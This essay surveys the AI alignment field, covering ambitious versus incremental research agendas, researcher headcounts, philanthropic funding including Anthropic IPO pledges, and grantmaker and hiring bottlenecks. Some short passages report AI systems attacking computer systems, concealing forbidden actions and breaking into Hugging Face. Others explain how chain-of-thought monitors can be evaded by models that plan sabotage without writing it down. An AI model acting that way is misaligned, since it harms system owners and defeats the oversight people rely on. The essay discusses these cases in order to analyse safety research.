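The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, works on failures too rare for testing to find. A developer who tries a million inputs will probably miss a failure that occurs on one input in a billion. ARC's researchers want to estimate the chance of such a failure from the network's internal structure, using what they call heuristic arguments. These resemble proofs but allow uncertain steps, such as treating two quantities as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. The same methods might reveal information that is inside a model but missing from its answers. If the methods worked on the largest models,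 a developer could estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe before release and train the model to reduce it.

Fully reverse engineering a model is nearly as ambitious. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the aim as a precise MRI that would completely reveal a model's inner workings. Reverse engineering doesn't quite meet the definition of a comprehensive solution, because an engineer who finds a hidden goal still needs a way to remove it.

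An incremental project might build a monitor that reads an AI agent's written reasoning for signs of sabotage, or investigate why an agent tried to cover up something it wasn't allowed to do. A company can use the results within months. A single research agenda can include both incremental and ambitious projects, so its name is a poor guide to what its researchers are attempting.

### Aschenbrenner's tour of the field in 2023

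In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards joined OpenAI to work on alignment, complained that "barely anyone is going for the throat" of the core difficulty, which he thought was supervision. Developers trained models on human judgements of their answers, but people wouldn't be able to judge the work of a system that surpassed them.

He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, a figure he thought generous, and at least 100,000 people working in machine learning. OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven members in a company of about 400. The research itself alarmed him more, and he reviewed it group by group. The table's middle column applies the definition above to each line of work, and the last column gives his verdict.

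| Line of work in 2023 | Aimed at the whole problem? | Aschenbrenner's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's heuristic arguments | Yes | Doubtful, because deep learning has advanced through experiments and hacks rather than proofs |
| Abstract theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and among independents | Yes | Very doubtful, because it had so little contact with real systems |
| Scalable oversight, with AI helping people to supervise AI | Yes, in stages | The nearest thing to a plausible plan, but too improvised to be the main one |
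| Mechanistic interpretability | Partly | Worth doing, but unlikely to be ready if very capable AI came soon |
| Training on human ratings | No | Worked well on current models and would predictably fail on superhuman ones |

Three of the five were attempts to solve the whole problem, so the essay is better evidence that convincing plans were scarce than that few people were trying. Aschenbrenner wanted research that could plausibly succeed within five years and that was tested on real models. Someone who expected to have thirty years, or who had more faith in mathematics, could have concluded from the same list that the field was working on the right things.

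Aschenbrenner was still optimistic. He argued that the effort spent on alignment up to then wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable. That is a good reply to people who give up because progress has been slow, but such a small effort is equally poor evidence that the problem is tractable. His confidence came mostly from his belief that researchers could now study alignment through experiments.

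One commenter rejected Aschenbrenner's premise that a solution exists. The commenter argued that no AI could be aligned with everyone, because people, companies and countries have conflicting values, and that animals have interests too. Aschenbrenner had set a narrower target, an AI that reliably does what its operator tells it to. By the commenter's standard, nobody has a comprehensive solution, even on paper. The definition of alignment used for head counts is much closer to Aschenbrenner's.

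### What researchers think, and a rough count

Many researchers shared Aschenbrenner's pessimism a year later. AE Studio, the consultancy with the programme of neglected approaches, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Roughly four in five had funding for their work, and three quarters had been doing it for more than a year. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that respondents didn't think the field was on track to solve alignment, and that in written answers they repeatedly called for approaches no one was yet pursuing.

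Berg and colleagues took the result as support for neglected approaches, and the written answers also support that reading. But someone who thinks the field is off track could also believe that the existing agendas are right but have too few people, or need ten more years than they will get. The question about being on track doesn't distinguish between these views, which imply different advice for a newcomer. Later polling is too limited to update the result. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*, for example, began with a panel of 14 researchers and was meant mainly to start discussion.

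Nobody seems to have measured how the field's effort divides between comprehensive and incremental work, but Arb's staff estimates can be used for a rough estimate. Of the agendas described earlier, three clearly aim at a whole solution: Scientist AI, guaranteed-safe AI and brainlike-AGI safety. Together they have between 12 and 115 people. That is between 2% and 14% of the field, using the total of about 710 people that excludes iterative alignment.

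The share of people working on the whole problem depends more on how one classifies the 100 to 200 people in reverse engineering than on any of these numbers. Counting all of them as working on the whole problem would raise the share to between 16% and 35%. The total also leaves out theory, where a good deal of work on the whole problem happens. The calculation supports the claim that a minority of the field works on the whole problem, but not the claim that almost nobody does.

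### Why the work drifts towards small steps

*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, argues that most alignment researchers choose questions on which they can make visible progress, whether or not the answers bear on the hardest part of alignment. It compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

The streetlight joke assumes that the keys are in the park, whereas alignment researchers disagree about where the solution lies. But researchers do have an incentive to work where results come more easily. An experiment on an existing model can produce a publishable result in weeks. A theorist may spend three years discovering that an idea doesn't work, and then have little to show an academic hiring committee. Once a group has its own methods and vocabulary, its members can also keep publishing for one another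 long after they have lost sight of the original purpose, and this can happen in ambitious research too.

Salaries also affect how many researchers attempt the whole problem. In May 2026 the interpretability researcher Dan Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that he wished the median safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, and that jobs and funding were "biased against research ambition". He thanked people who had risked ambitious work and failed, including those whose failure others could have predicted. He later gave the example of Steven Byrnes, who works on brainlike-AGI safety. Braun expected that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious work at an AI company.

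Braun was more cautious about funders. All the ambitious directions he had in mind received some money, and he thought Coefficient Giving was actively trying to support more. Such proposals are hard to judge because they rarely have good short-term milestones and often come from people without an obvious track record, so a funder has little to go on except its own opinion of the idea. Braun suspected this was true of any research field and didn't claim that grantmakers could easily fix it.

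Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research, replied that he couldn't judge the complaint without knowing which ambitious work Braun meant. He was glad ARC had tried its programme, but he thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because the people who went into it could have done something more useful. He also thought the air of ambition had made the research worse. He wished its researchers had turned to practical problems earlier, or had been much more careful when describing their progress towards the grand goal.

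Shlegeris's objection is serious for anyone who reasons from neglectedness. If a hundred capable people spend five years on an ambitious agenda, they give up five hundred researcher-years of monitoring, testing and control research. The size of that loss depends on replaceability, meaning how far other people would have done the same work anyway, and on whether those hundred would have joined the field without interpretability to attract them. Shlegeris gave no estimate of either.

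Braun answered that they probably disagreed about how much more valuable ambitious work is than incremental work. By "ambitious" he meant research on fundamental problems that, if solved, would abruptly improve people's ability to control AI, which is a looser standard than a comprehensive solution. He counted deep learning theory, the mathematical theory of agents, Byrnes's work and some interpretability as ambitious, but applying an existing interpretability tool to a new problem as incremental. He also encouraged narrow projects, particularly for new researchers, as long as they know the project is narrow and why they chose it.

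### Whether small steps add up

The best argument for incremental work is that alignment may not be missing a big idea. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that researchers need ways to turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what users intend, and that finding them will take many rounds of experiments. Researchers can then test the previous round's methods on each new model. If very capable AI arrives within three years, work that developers can use immediately also has a large advantage over a theory that needs ten years.

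A bolder version of the argument is that people only have to align an AI capable enough to do alignment research. That system could help align its more capable successor, which could help with the next, and the researchers who made the first step reliable would have contributed to every later step. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* doesn't go this far. It treats AI as an assistant in the experiments and warns against waiting for AI to solve alignment, because AI will keep getting more capable in the meantime.

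The bolder version gets riskier as the number of handovers grows. If each handover had a 95% chance (an invented figure) of preserving the goals that people intended, ten in a row would have only about a 60% chance. People might improve those odds by catching and repairing some errors between steps, but checking becomes harder as the successors grow more capable. Aschenbrenner imagined a future model that proposes a new AI system in hundreds of thousands of lines of code, together with a method for aligning it. If no person can follow either one, asking the model whether the method works only helps if the model is honest, which people wouldn't know.

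Partial safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a company runs three monitors that each miss one in ten acts of sabotage. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one act in a thousand. But if all three read the model's written reasoning, a model that can plan sabotage without writing the plan down may get past all of them.

Developers have already seen a move in that direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings mean that the growth of a single ability can weaken many safeguards at once, though not that these models are hiding sabotage.

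Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's co-founder and chief scientist, expects a larger break of this kind. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed of 80,000 Hours, he predicted a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and said that nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' plans will survive it. Developers have no principled account of when methods they refined by trial and error on weaker models will stop working. Gillen observes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that AI developers, unlike most engineers, largely can't reason about conditions they haven't yet seen.

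These arguments give stronger reasons to want a comprehensive solution than to expect one. Resolution says it knows of no approach highly likely to succeed by itself. It also concedes that its theories will describe simplified "toy" versions of real systems, so even a formal proof would leave doubts that experiments would need to reduce. Someone could accept everything Irving says about the companies' plans and still decide that better monitors are the most useful thing to build in the time left.

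### Opposite moves in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team used to spend most of its effort trying to fully understand neural networks by splitting them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does more basic research on how models think and generalise.

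Lindsey's reasons for the change are mostly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers are well placed to find out. The incentives Braun described don't explain the change very well, since this was a well-funded team inside a leading company.

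Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team urged more researchers to follow and reported that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to neglected problems outside the traditional field. Because two of the best-known teams have moved away from reverse engineering whole models, that agenda may be less crowded than its 2025 staff numbers suggest.

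They may have left too early. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence that made full understanding look so hard. Researchers had believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, so anyone studying a network would first have to untangle it with a second model. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, Cammarata's group estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

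Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to also falls far short of explaining why a model deceived somebody. Still, if the result holds, one more person working on ambitious interpretability became more valuable in the same year that a leading team moved away from it.

Resolution is a much larger attempt to solve the whole problem. Its founders came from the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how networks learn. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes Resolution's purpose as speeding up rigorous alignment research, which mostly happens at academic pace while the companies work with faster feedback and more resources. Resolution wants either more confidence, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that the result will be safe, or evidence of why that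 is hard to achieve.

Resolution plans to pursue several approaches at once and combine them. For example, the mathematics of learning might show when in training developers can best influence a model, and scalable oversight would show what to teach it then. Neither is a complete solution alone, but a partial success in one could fill a gap in the other. This is Resolution's main argument for having them in one organisation instead of several small ones that exchange ideas twice a year. It also intends to automate much of the work, because proofs and experiments provide two different checks on what an automated researcher produces.

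Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company instead. They believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that people who join with other plans get drawn into urgent work on current models. Lindsey's later announcement is consistent with this. Independence would also make it easier to raise the alarm if the research turned up only obstacles.

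A single organisation of this size can noticeably change how neglected comprehensive work is. With 12 people on the three comprehensive agendas and about 700 on other work, the logarithmic model implies that one more person does more good on the comprehensive agendas if they are at least 2% as promising as all the other work together. With 115 people on those agendas, the threshold is 16%. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years of launch. Adding 80 people to the 115 would raise the threshold to 28%, although some of those 80 already did similar research elsewhere.

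The effect is clearest in the mathematical theory of agents, where Arb found only three named researchers in 2025. Resolution's new team in that area starts with five, and Gillen expects to recruit more experienced people soon, with interns and junior researchers later. Resolution as a whole has no current plans to take on people who still need substantial mentoring. It admits that hiring experienced researchers may leave fewer of them to start other groups or train beginners. Someone new to the field could therefore have trouble finding anyone to teach them how to work on the whole problem, even if they agree that it is neglected.

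## Funding records and the shortage of people to spend the money

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, the $160 million for Resolution, is less than a sixth of what the funder expected to commit to the field in 2026. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and by September 2026 were on track to pass $1 billion for the year. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

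A commitment can cover more than one year of spending. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Even with 80 staff, Resolution would have $2 million per person, so its grant must either last several years or pay for a lot of computing power. Epoch's funding comes from the same budget, but its work isn't alignment research.

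On 80,000 Hours' scale, this one funder's commitments lowered the field's neglectedness score from about 5.5 in 2024 to 4 in 2026. Spreading each commitment over two years would raise both years' scores by 0.6. A head count of 600 to 1,700 people gives a score between 5.5 and 6.4. 80,000 Hours uses the lower of the funding and head-count scores, so on its scale technical AI safety is now less neglected than it would be by head count alone.

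### The other funders

The table gives rough figures for the larger philanthropic funders of AI safety. These figures include policy work, which is probably why Coefficient Giving's published grants for 2025 come to about $400 million here instead of $351 million.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Its own forecast |
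| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors | $60M | $350M | Growth in the first half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI | $0 | $250M | A guess, from $130M announced by the summer |
| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M | Its own plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M | The middle of its planned range |
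| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | A guess |
| Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors share costs | $0 | $20M | A guess, for its first year |
| Manifund, a platform for small public grants | $6M | $6M | The first half of the year, doubled |

Including a few smaller funds, the totals are about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, also put money into Lightcone Commons. These overlaps are small compared with the uncertainty about Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, which together account for a third of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation's figure also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

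Governments give less grant money but pay many salaries directly. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, pays its own technical staff, and in 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million for outside researchers. Schmidt Sciences was one of the project's backers, so adding the whole sum to the table would count some money twice.

Grant totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers, which may be a large part of the money spent on alignment. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

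### What AI shares may bring

Much larger sums could come from people and charities that own parts of AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. His projection covers every charitable cause and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing on the stock market, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated at least $37 billion a year in May, which Pollard (2026) describes as "napkin math" in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

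Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reviewed what the company, its staff and its founders had promised.

| Promised money | Rough value | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Anthropic has put the shares into a company it owns, but has given no timetable for paying anything out |
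| Shares that employees have pledged | $23 billion at about $95 a share | Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Shares that Anthropic adds to match employees' pledges | $53 billion at about $95 a share | They depend on the employees' donations |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Nothing legally binds the founders, and they must hold most of their shares for up to a year |

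The founders' pledge is the least certain. In its filing, Anthropic calls it one of several "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The matching programme looks firmer. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company's figures for prospective investors already included a large non-cash expense for charity. But employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which let a donor claim the tax deduction now and choose a charity later, with no deadline.

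These sums also change with the share price. TechCrunch valued the shares in the first three rows at $156 billion on the day they began trading, and by Monday 23 November they were worth about $144 billion. That $12 billion paper loss was roughly twelve times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to technical safety in 2026.

Canelakes reported no payments from any of these four sources by 23 November. Two separate gifts from Anthropic did not pay for alignment research. The company had promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and other local causes. It had also given $40 million during the year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

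Nobody knows what share of the coming money will go to AI safety. Anthropic suggests that its fund might make large donations to ordinary charities, or pay people directly if AI disrupts their work. Pollard found that charities working on extreme poverty, global health and animal welfare were also preparing for donations, and at least one of the founders planned to give to a savings programme for American children. Coefficient Giving has promised some of the future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments for mosquito nets, as the Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

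The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values that stake at $130 billion, based on a valuation of about $500 billion for OpenAI. Others start from about $850 billion and put the stake at about $220 billion. The foundation plans to give away about $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which is less than 1% of the stake by either estimate.

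If even 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than the funders in the first table together expected to commit in 2026. For now, though, someone choosing a job can rely only on the money in the first table.

### How good projects go unpaid

In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a lack of money was limiting the field. He had good reason to think so. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, had collapsed with the exchange in November 2022, and people who had left their jobs to start safety organisations were competing for the remaining funding. The same claim would need much stronger evidence given 2026 budgets.

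But a funding gap, meaning work that goes unfunded even though a funder would judge it worth paying for, can exist even when there is enough money. Funders also need grantmakers to find, judge and shape projects, and an applicant whose proposal nobody has time to read can't tell a shortage of grantmakers from a shortage of money. When Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back those grants over the previous year or two.

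Favaloro added that when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. If that was typical, more grantmakers could have helped only by improving weak proposals or persuading people to begin new projects.

Luke Muehlhauser made the strongest case for hiring more grantmakers in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026). He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, as grants or investments, and that most of it depended on a tiny number of people who could find uses for it. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. When a strong candidate turned down an offer, the team often went without another grantmaker instead of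 hiring a slightly weaker one.

Grantmakers spend only part of their time on proposals and renewals. Muehlhauser's team was shifting towards creating new organisations, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies or additional specialist auditors. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* calls this active grantmaking. A grantmaker might write a plan for a new organisation and pitch it to possible founders, or persuade an existing group to take on a new line of work. This takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications, and Coefficient Giving had closed one of its open calls for proposals to make room for it.

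### Scott Alexander's objection

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each put another $10 million to good use. He sometimes assesses applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two and then directs millions of dollars based on fairly simple judgements about which groups seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

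Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still want money:

- It wants donations from other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, and those are harder to get.
- It could use more money to do some good, but less good per dollar than the funder's other options.
- It has found a new use for money since its last grant, and nobody has had time to reassess it.
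- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or expansion.

Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. The first is a shortage of other donors, and the second isn't a funding gap by the definition above, because the funder has decided that the money would do more good elsewhere. Alexander's five organisations therefore don't refute Muehlhauser, and we can't tell whether they support him without knowing which reason applied to each. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of the organisations, mostly within the past year.

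Muehlhauser's account of the Survival and Flourishing Fund is more persuasive. As far as he knew, the fund chose almost entirely among applications, whereas his new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders. Someone can evaluate applications well in a month without being ready to do that other work.

Other readers doubted that the second job was worth so many people. One argued that Coefficient Giving had plenty of money but few strong applicants, and that hiring grantmakers would help only if active grantmaking worked. He had seen no convincing evidence that it did. It is hard to persuade people to carry out someone else's idea, and the best founders usually have something good to do already. Coefficient Giving has helped to start organisations, but it hasn't published how many attempts failed.

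Its growth offers better evidence. Julian Hazell, one of its grantmakers, reported that the technical safety team tripled in size in a year while its grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, and that impact per dollar stayed about the same. We would expect this if a shortage of staff had been limiting its grants. However, the team was judging its own grants, and good opportunities may have increased that year for other reasons.

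### Twenty-eight people per grantmaker

One sceptic tried to check the bottleneck by dividing the extrapolated figure of about 1,400 FTEs in AI safety by Hazell's count of about 50 full-time grantmakers, which gives 28 FTEs per grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker would handle about three organisations, and many renewals should need little review. The load might be lower still, because many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and never apply for grants.

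The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who thought 1,400 was too low also objected to comparing the number of grantmakers with the number of people already in the field. They thought the comparison should use the number of people who could be working on AI safety if somebody funded them, because part of a grantmaker's job is to bring those people into the field. Some grant renewals are quick, but others include months of advice on strategy and hiring.

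The sceptic wasn't convinced. He noted that many people think almost anyone could in principle work on AI safety, so a ratio based on potential workers would justify any number of grantmakers. His own ratio has some use as an outer limit, because a field with one grantmaker per researcher would plainly have too many.

Coefficient Giving's spending figures also support his doubts. It has about 70 staff on AI safety and expected to commit about $1 billion in 2026, or about $14 million per staff member. Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new grantmaker is more than twice that. Both figures could be right, since some of the 70 have other jobs, such as operations, but an average new hire is unlikely to direct $100 million without making very large grants.

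Grants have become larger. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants of over $20 million in 2026. It also reduced its checks on proposals, so a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation about an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, it approved an initial $10 million. Critics had asked in May why it didn't check proposals less carefully, and by September it was partly doing so. Even then, it called staff time the main limit on its impact.

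### Fifteen hundred applicants for a scarce job

When Coefficient Giving advertised these jobs, it extended the deadline because too few people had applied. It later told rejected candidates by email that more than 1,500 people had applied. One of the readers who objected to Muehlhauser's post took this as proof that the bottleneck did not exist.

Muehlhauser's account is better evidence about which people are scarce. He said that his team often ended a hiring round with too few candidates above its bar, and that it kept the bar high partly because its managers had little time to train people. He also said that generalist grantmakers could come straight from university, and listed four colleagues hired that early who had soon directed large sums. The shortage therefore seems to be mainly of managers and of people with a particular kind of judgement.

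His critics asked reasonable questions. If managers are scarce, why not hire more? If every unfilled job leaves millions unspent, why not take a slightly weaker candidate? Muehlhauser mentioned "several reasons" for the high bar but explained only the one about managers. A bad grantmaker can also do harm by funding a project that damages the field or takes good people from better work, but he didn't estimate how often that happens.

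The claim about idle money needs a discount too. Muehlhauser wrote that without another grantmaker, the money would usually sit in an account for a year. The grantmaker therefore gets $30 million of work started a year earlier, which is worth much less than the work itself. If a year's delay makes a dollar 20% less useful, because organisations need time to grow before very capable AI arrives, the earlier start is worth $6 million. That is still a lot for one person's year, but it depends on the 20%, which is an invented figure, and on how good the grants are.

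### What people and dollars add

These disputes come down to which ingredient is scarce. Suppose that research needs people, money and grantmakers in fixed proportions. Let $T$ be the number of people able and willing to do the research, $F$ the yearly funding, $c$ the yearly cost of one researcher, $M$ the number of grantmakers and $g$ the number of researchers each can get funded. With logarithmic returns, progress is

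$$P = k \ln \min\left(\frac{F}{c},\ T,\ gM\right)$$

Only the smallest of the three terms matters. If 1,000 people are available and each costs $250,000 a year, $168 million pays for 672 of them. Another $250,000 would then fund one more person, but another candidate would not increase the number funded. This is the situation Wentworth described. $1 billion would pay for 4,000 people, but only 1,000 are available, so more money would not put anyone else to work.

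Whether the field needs more researchers or more grantmakers depends on $g$, the number of people each grantmaker can support. If 50 grantmakers can each support 28 people, they can fund 1,400, more than the 1,000 available, so an extra researcher can start work immediately and an extra grantmaker would have no one to fund. If each can support only 15, the field employs 750 people while 250 wait for funding, and another grantmaker would let 15 of them start work. The sceptic who cites the ratio thinks the first case is closer to the truth, and Muehlhauser thinks the second is.

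Real fields are more flexible, because money can raise salaries enough to attract people from AI companies, or buy computing power that makes each researcher more productive. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to use it for both. The earlier square-root model of funding and talent allows for this substitution, and in that model a researcher-year is worth $F/T$ in donations. If $F$ is Coefficient Giving's commitments and $T$ is McAleese's count growing at 21% a year, a researcher-year was worth about $340,000 in 2024 and $1.4 million in 2026.

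So the donation needed to match the value of one person's work grew about fourfold in two years. In the square-root model, this is entirely because each dollar became less valuable. Extra money increases a researcher's absolute contribution only when money can't easily replace people, as in the first model. On either model, the case for choosing research over a high-paid job with large donations is stronger in 2026 than in 2024. But someone choosing between alignment and another field needs to know which model is closer to the truth.

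Coefficient Giving's own description, "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", supports the first. The organisation has a reason to say this because it is trying to recruit those people, but it is also best placed to know. It needs people who can turn money into good research, which many newcomers can't yet do without a senior researcher's guidance.

### Small and politically awkward projects

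Some projects are still short of money. Coefficient Giving published 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million each. Manifund made 234, averaging about $26,000. A small grant takes much of the same legal and administrative work as a large one, so a funder short of staff has good reason to favour large grants. An independent researcher who needs $50,000 must therefore look mainly to small funders. One of the best known, the Long-Term Future Fund, warned in 2026 that a transition period might delay its payments.

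Lightcone Commons grew out of the same complaint. Its founders believe that many of the most effective grants are small, and that funders often police their grantees' reputations and associations to protect their own. The platform lets donors who like the same project split its cost and pays outside evaluators 2% of the money donors allocate on their advice.

The law also limits funding for political work. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for lobbying or political gifts. By early 2025, Good Ventures had also stopped funding several other kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, groups close to the rationalist community and research on whether digital minds could be conscious.

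Coefficient Giving has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety dollar from Good Ventures. If that still holds, a well-advised outside donor can make up much of the sixfold fall in a dollar's value since 2024 that logarithmic returns imply. Donors need the advice to tell whether a project the largest funder rejected is merely awkward to fund or actually bad.

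Some of these gaps are closing. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offers about $10 million, in partnership with Macroscopic Ventures, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence 1* describes an independent grantmaker's plan to support technical work only if it is ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. A researcher with an unusual theory can apply to more funders than in 2023, even if none of them can make a grant as large as Resolution's.

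### One large funder and one source of wealth

Based on the table's figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 72% of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2025 and should provide about 56% in 2026. Many organisations have depended on it for around 80% of their budgets. If it misjudges an approach, few other funders can sustain it, and researchers may avoid it because they expect to be turned down. The funder can be wrong. One of Muehlhauser's critics cited its early grant to OpenAI, which looks much worse in hindsight.

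Its falling share may make the field's funding look more independent than it is. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic, and in 2025 they moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting from it personally. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI. The OpenAI Foundation's assets come from OpenAI. A researcher with five funders could therefore lose most of them in a single crash in AI valuations.

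Chen asked people who follow AI safety funding how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, since money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is partly right, because slower progress in AI leaves more years for the research. But if funding collapsed and AI development resumed two years later, the organisations that had closed would be hard to rebuild.

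Wealth from AI companies may also influence which research gets done. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their market value. Donors who made their money at Anthropic know the technical problems well, but they may prefer to fund research that helps companies build AI safely rather than campaigns to slow or stop its development. Most of these donors can't sell their shares, so there is little evidence yet on how they will give.

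The Future Fund's collapse shows the risk of taking a job that depends on the value of those shares. An already approved two-year grant can survive a fall in the stock market, but a new organisation that plans to hire fifty people with next year's donations might not. Before joining such an organisation, a researcher should ask how many months of salaries it has in the bank.

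## What hiring managers and training programmes report

METR offers up to $503,000 a year and still can't hire all the researchers it wants. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would ideally make the 35-person group many times larger, and could raise the money but not find the people. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, she thinks a lack of talent is the main limit on AI safety research in general. Yet the field's training programmes turn away most of their applicants, so the shortage must be of particular kinds of people.

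The most detailed evidence on what kinds of people the field lacks comes from MATS, a fellowship programme. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of them on the technical side. MATS chose the organisations based on its own view of the field, and describes the report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

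Interviews like these are good evidence of how hiring works, because the people who turn candidates down usually know why. Teichman didn't count vacancies, though, so the interviews tell us little about how many more people the field could employ. MATS also raises money to train researchers, which gives it a reason to find shortages that training could fix. But his main finding, that the field already has many talented juniors and can't absorb them, goes against the interests of a programme that trains mostly junior people.

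### Too few supervisors

Teichman traces the problem to a shortage of senior researchers, each of whom can supervise only a few juniors well. Once an organisation's seniors are at that limit, another junior adds little, even if the organisation can afford the salary. It therefore looks for people who can choose and carry out their own projects, most of whom are experienced.

Because supervision is scarce, a weak hire also takes up supervisors' time that a better one could have used. Employers therefore trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a colleague whose standards they know, more than interviews or even publications. A fellowship gives them several months of that experience, which is one reason so many people enter the field that way.

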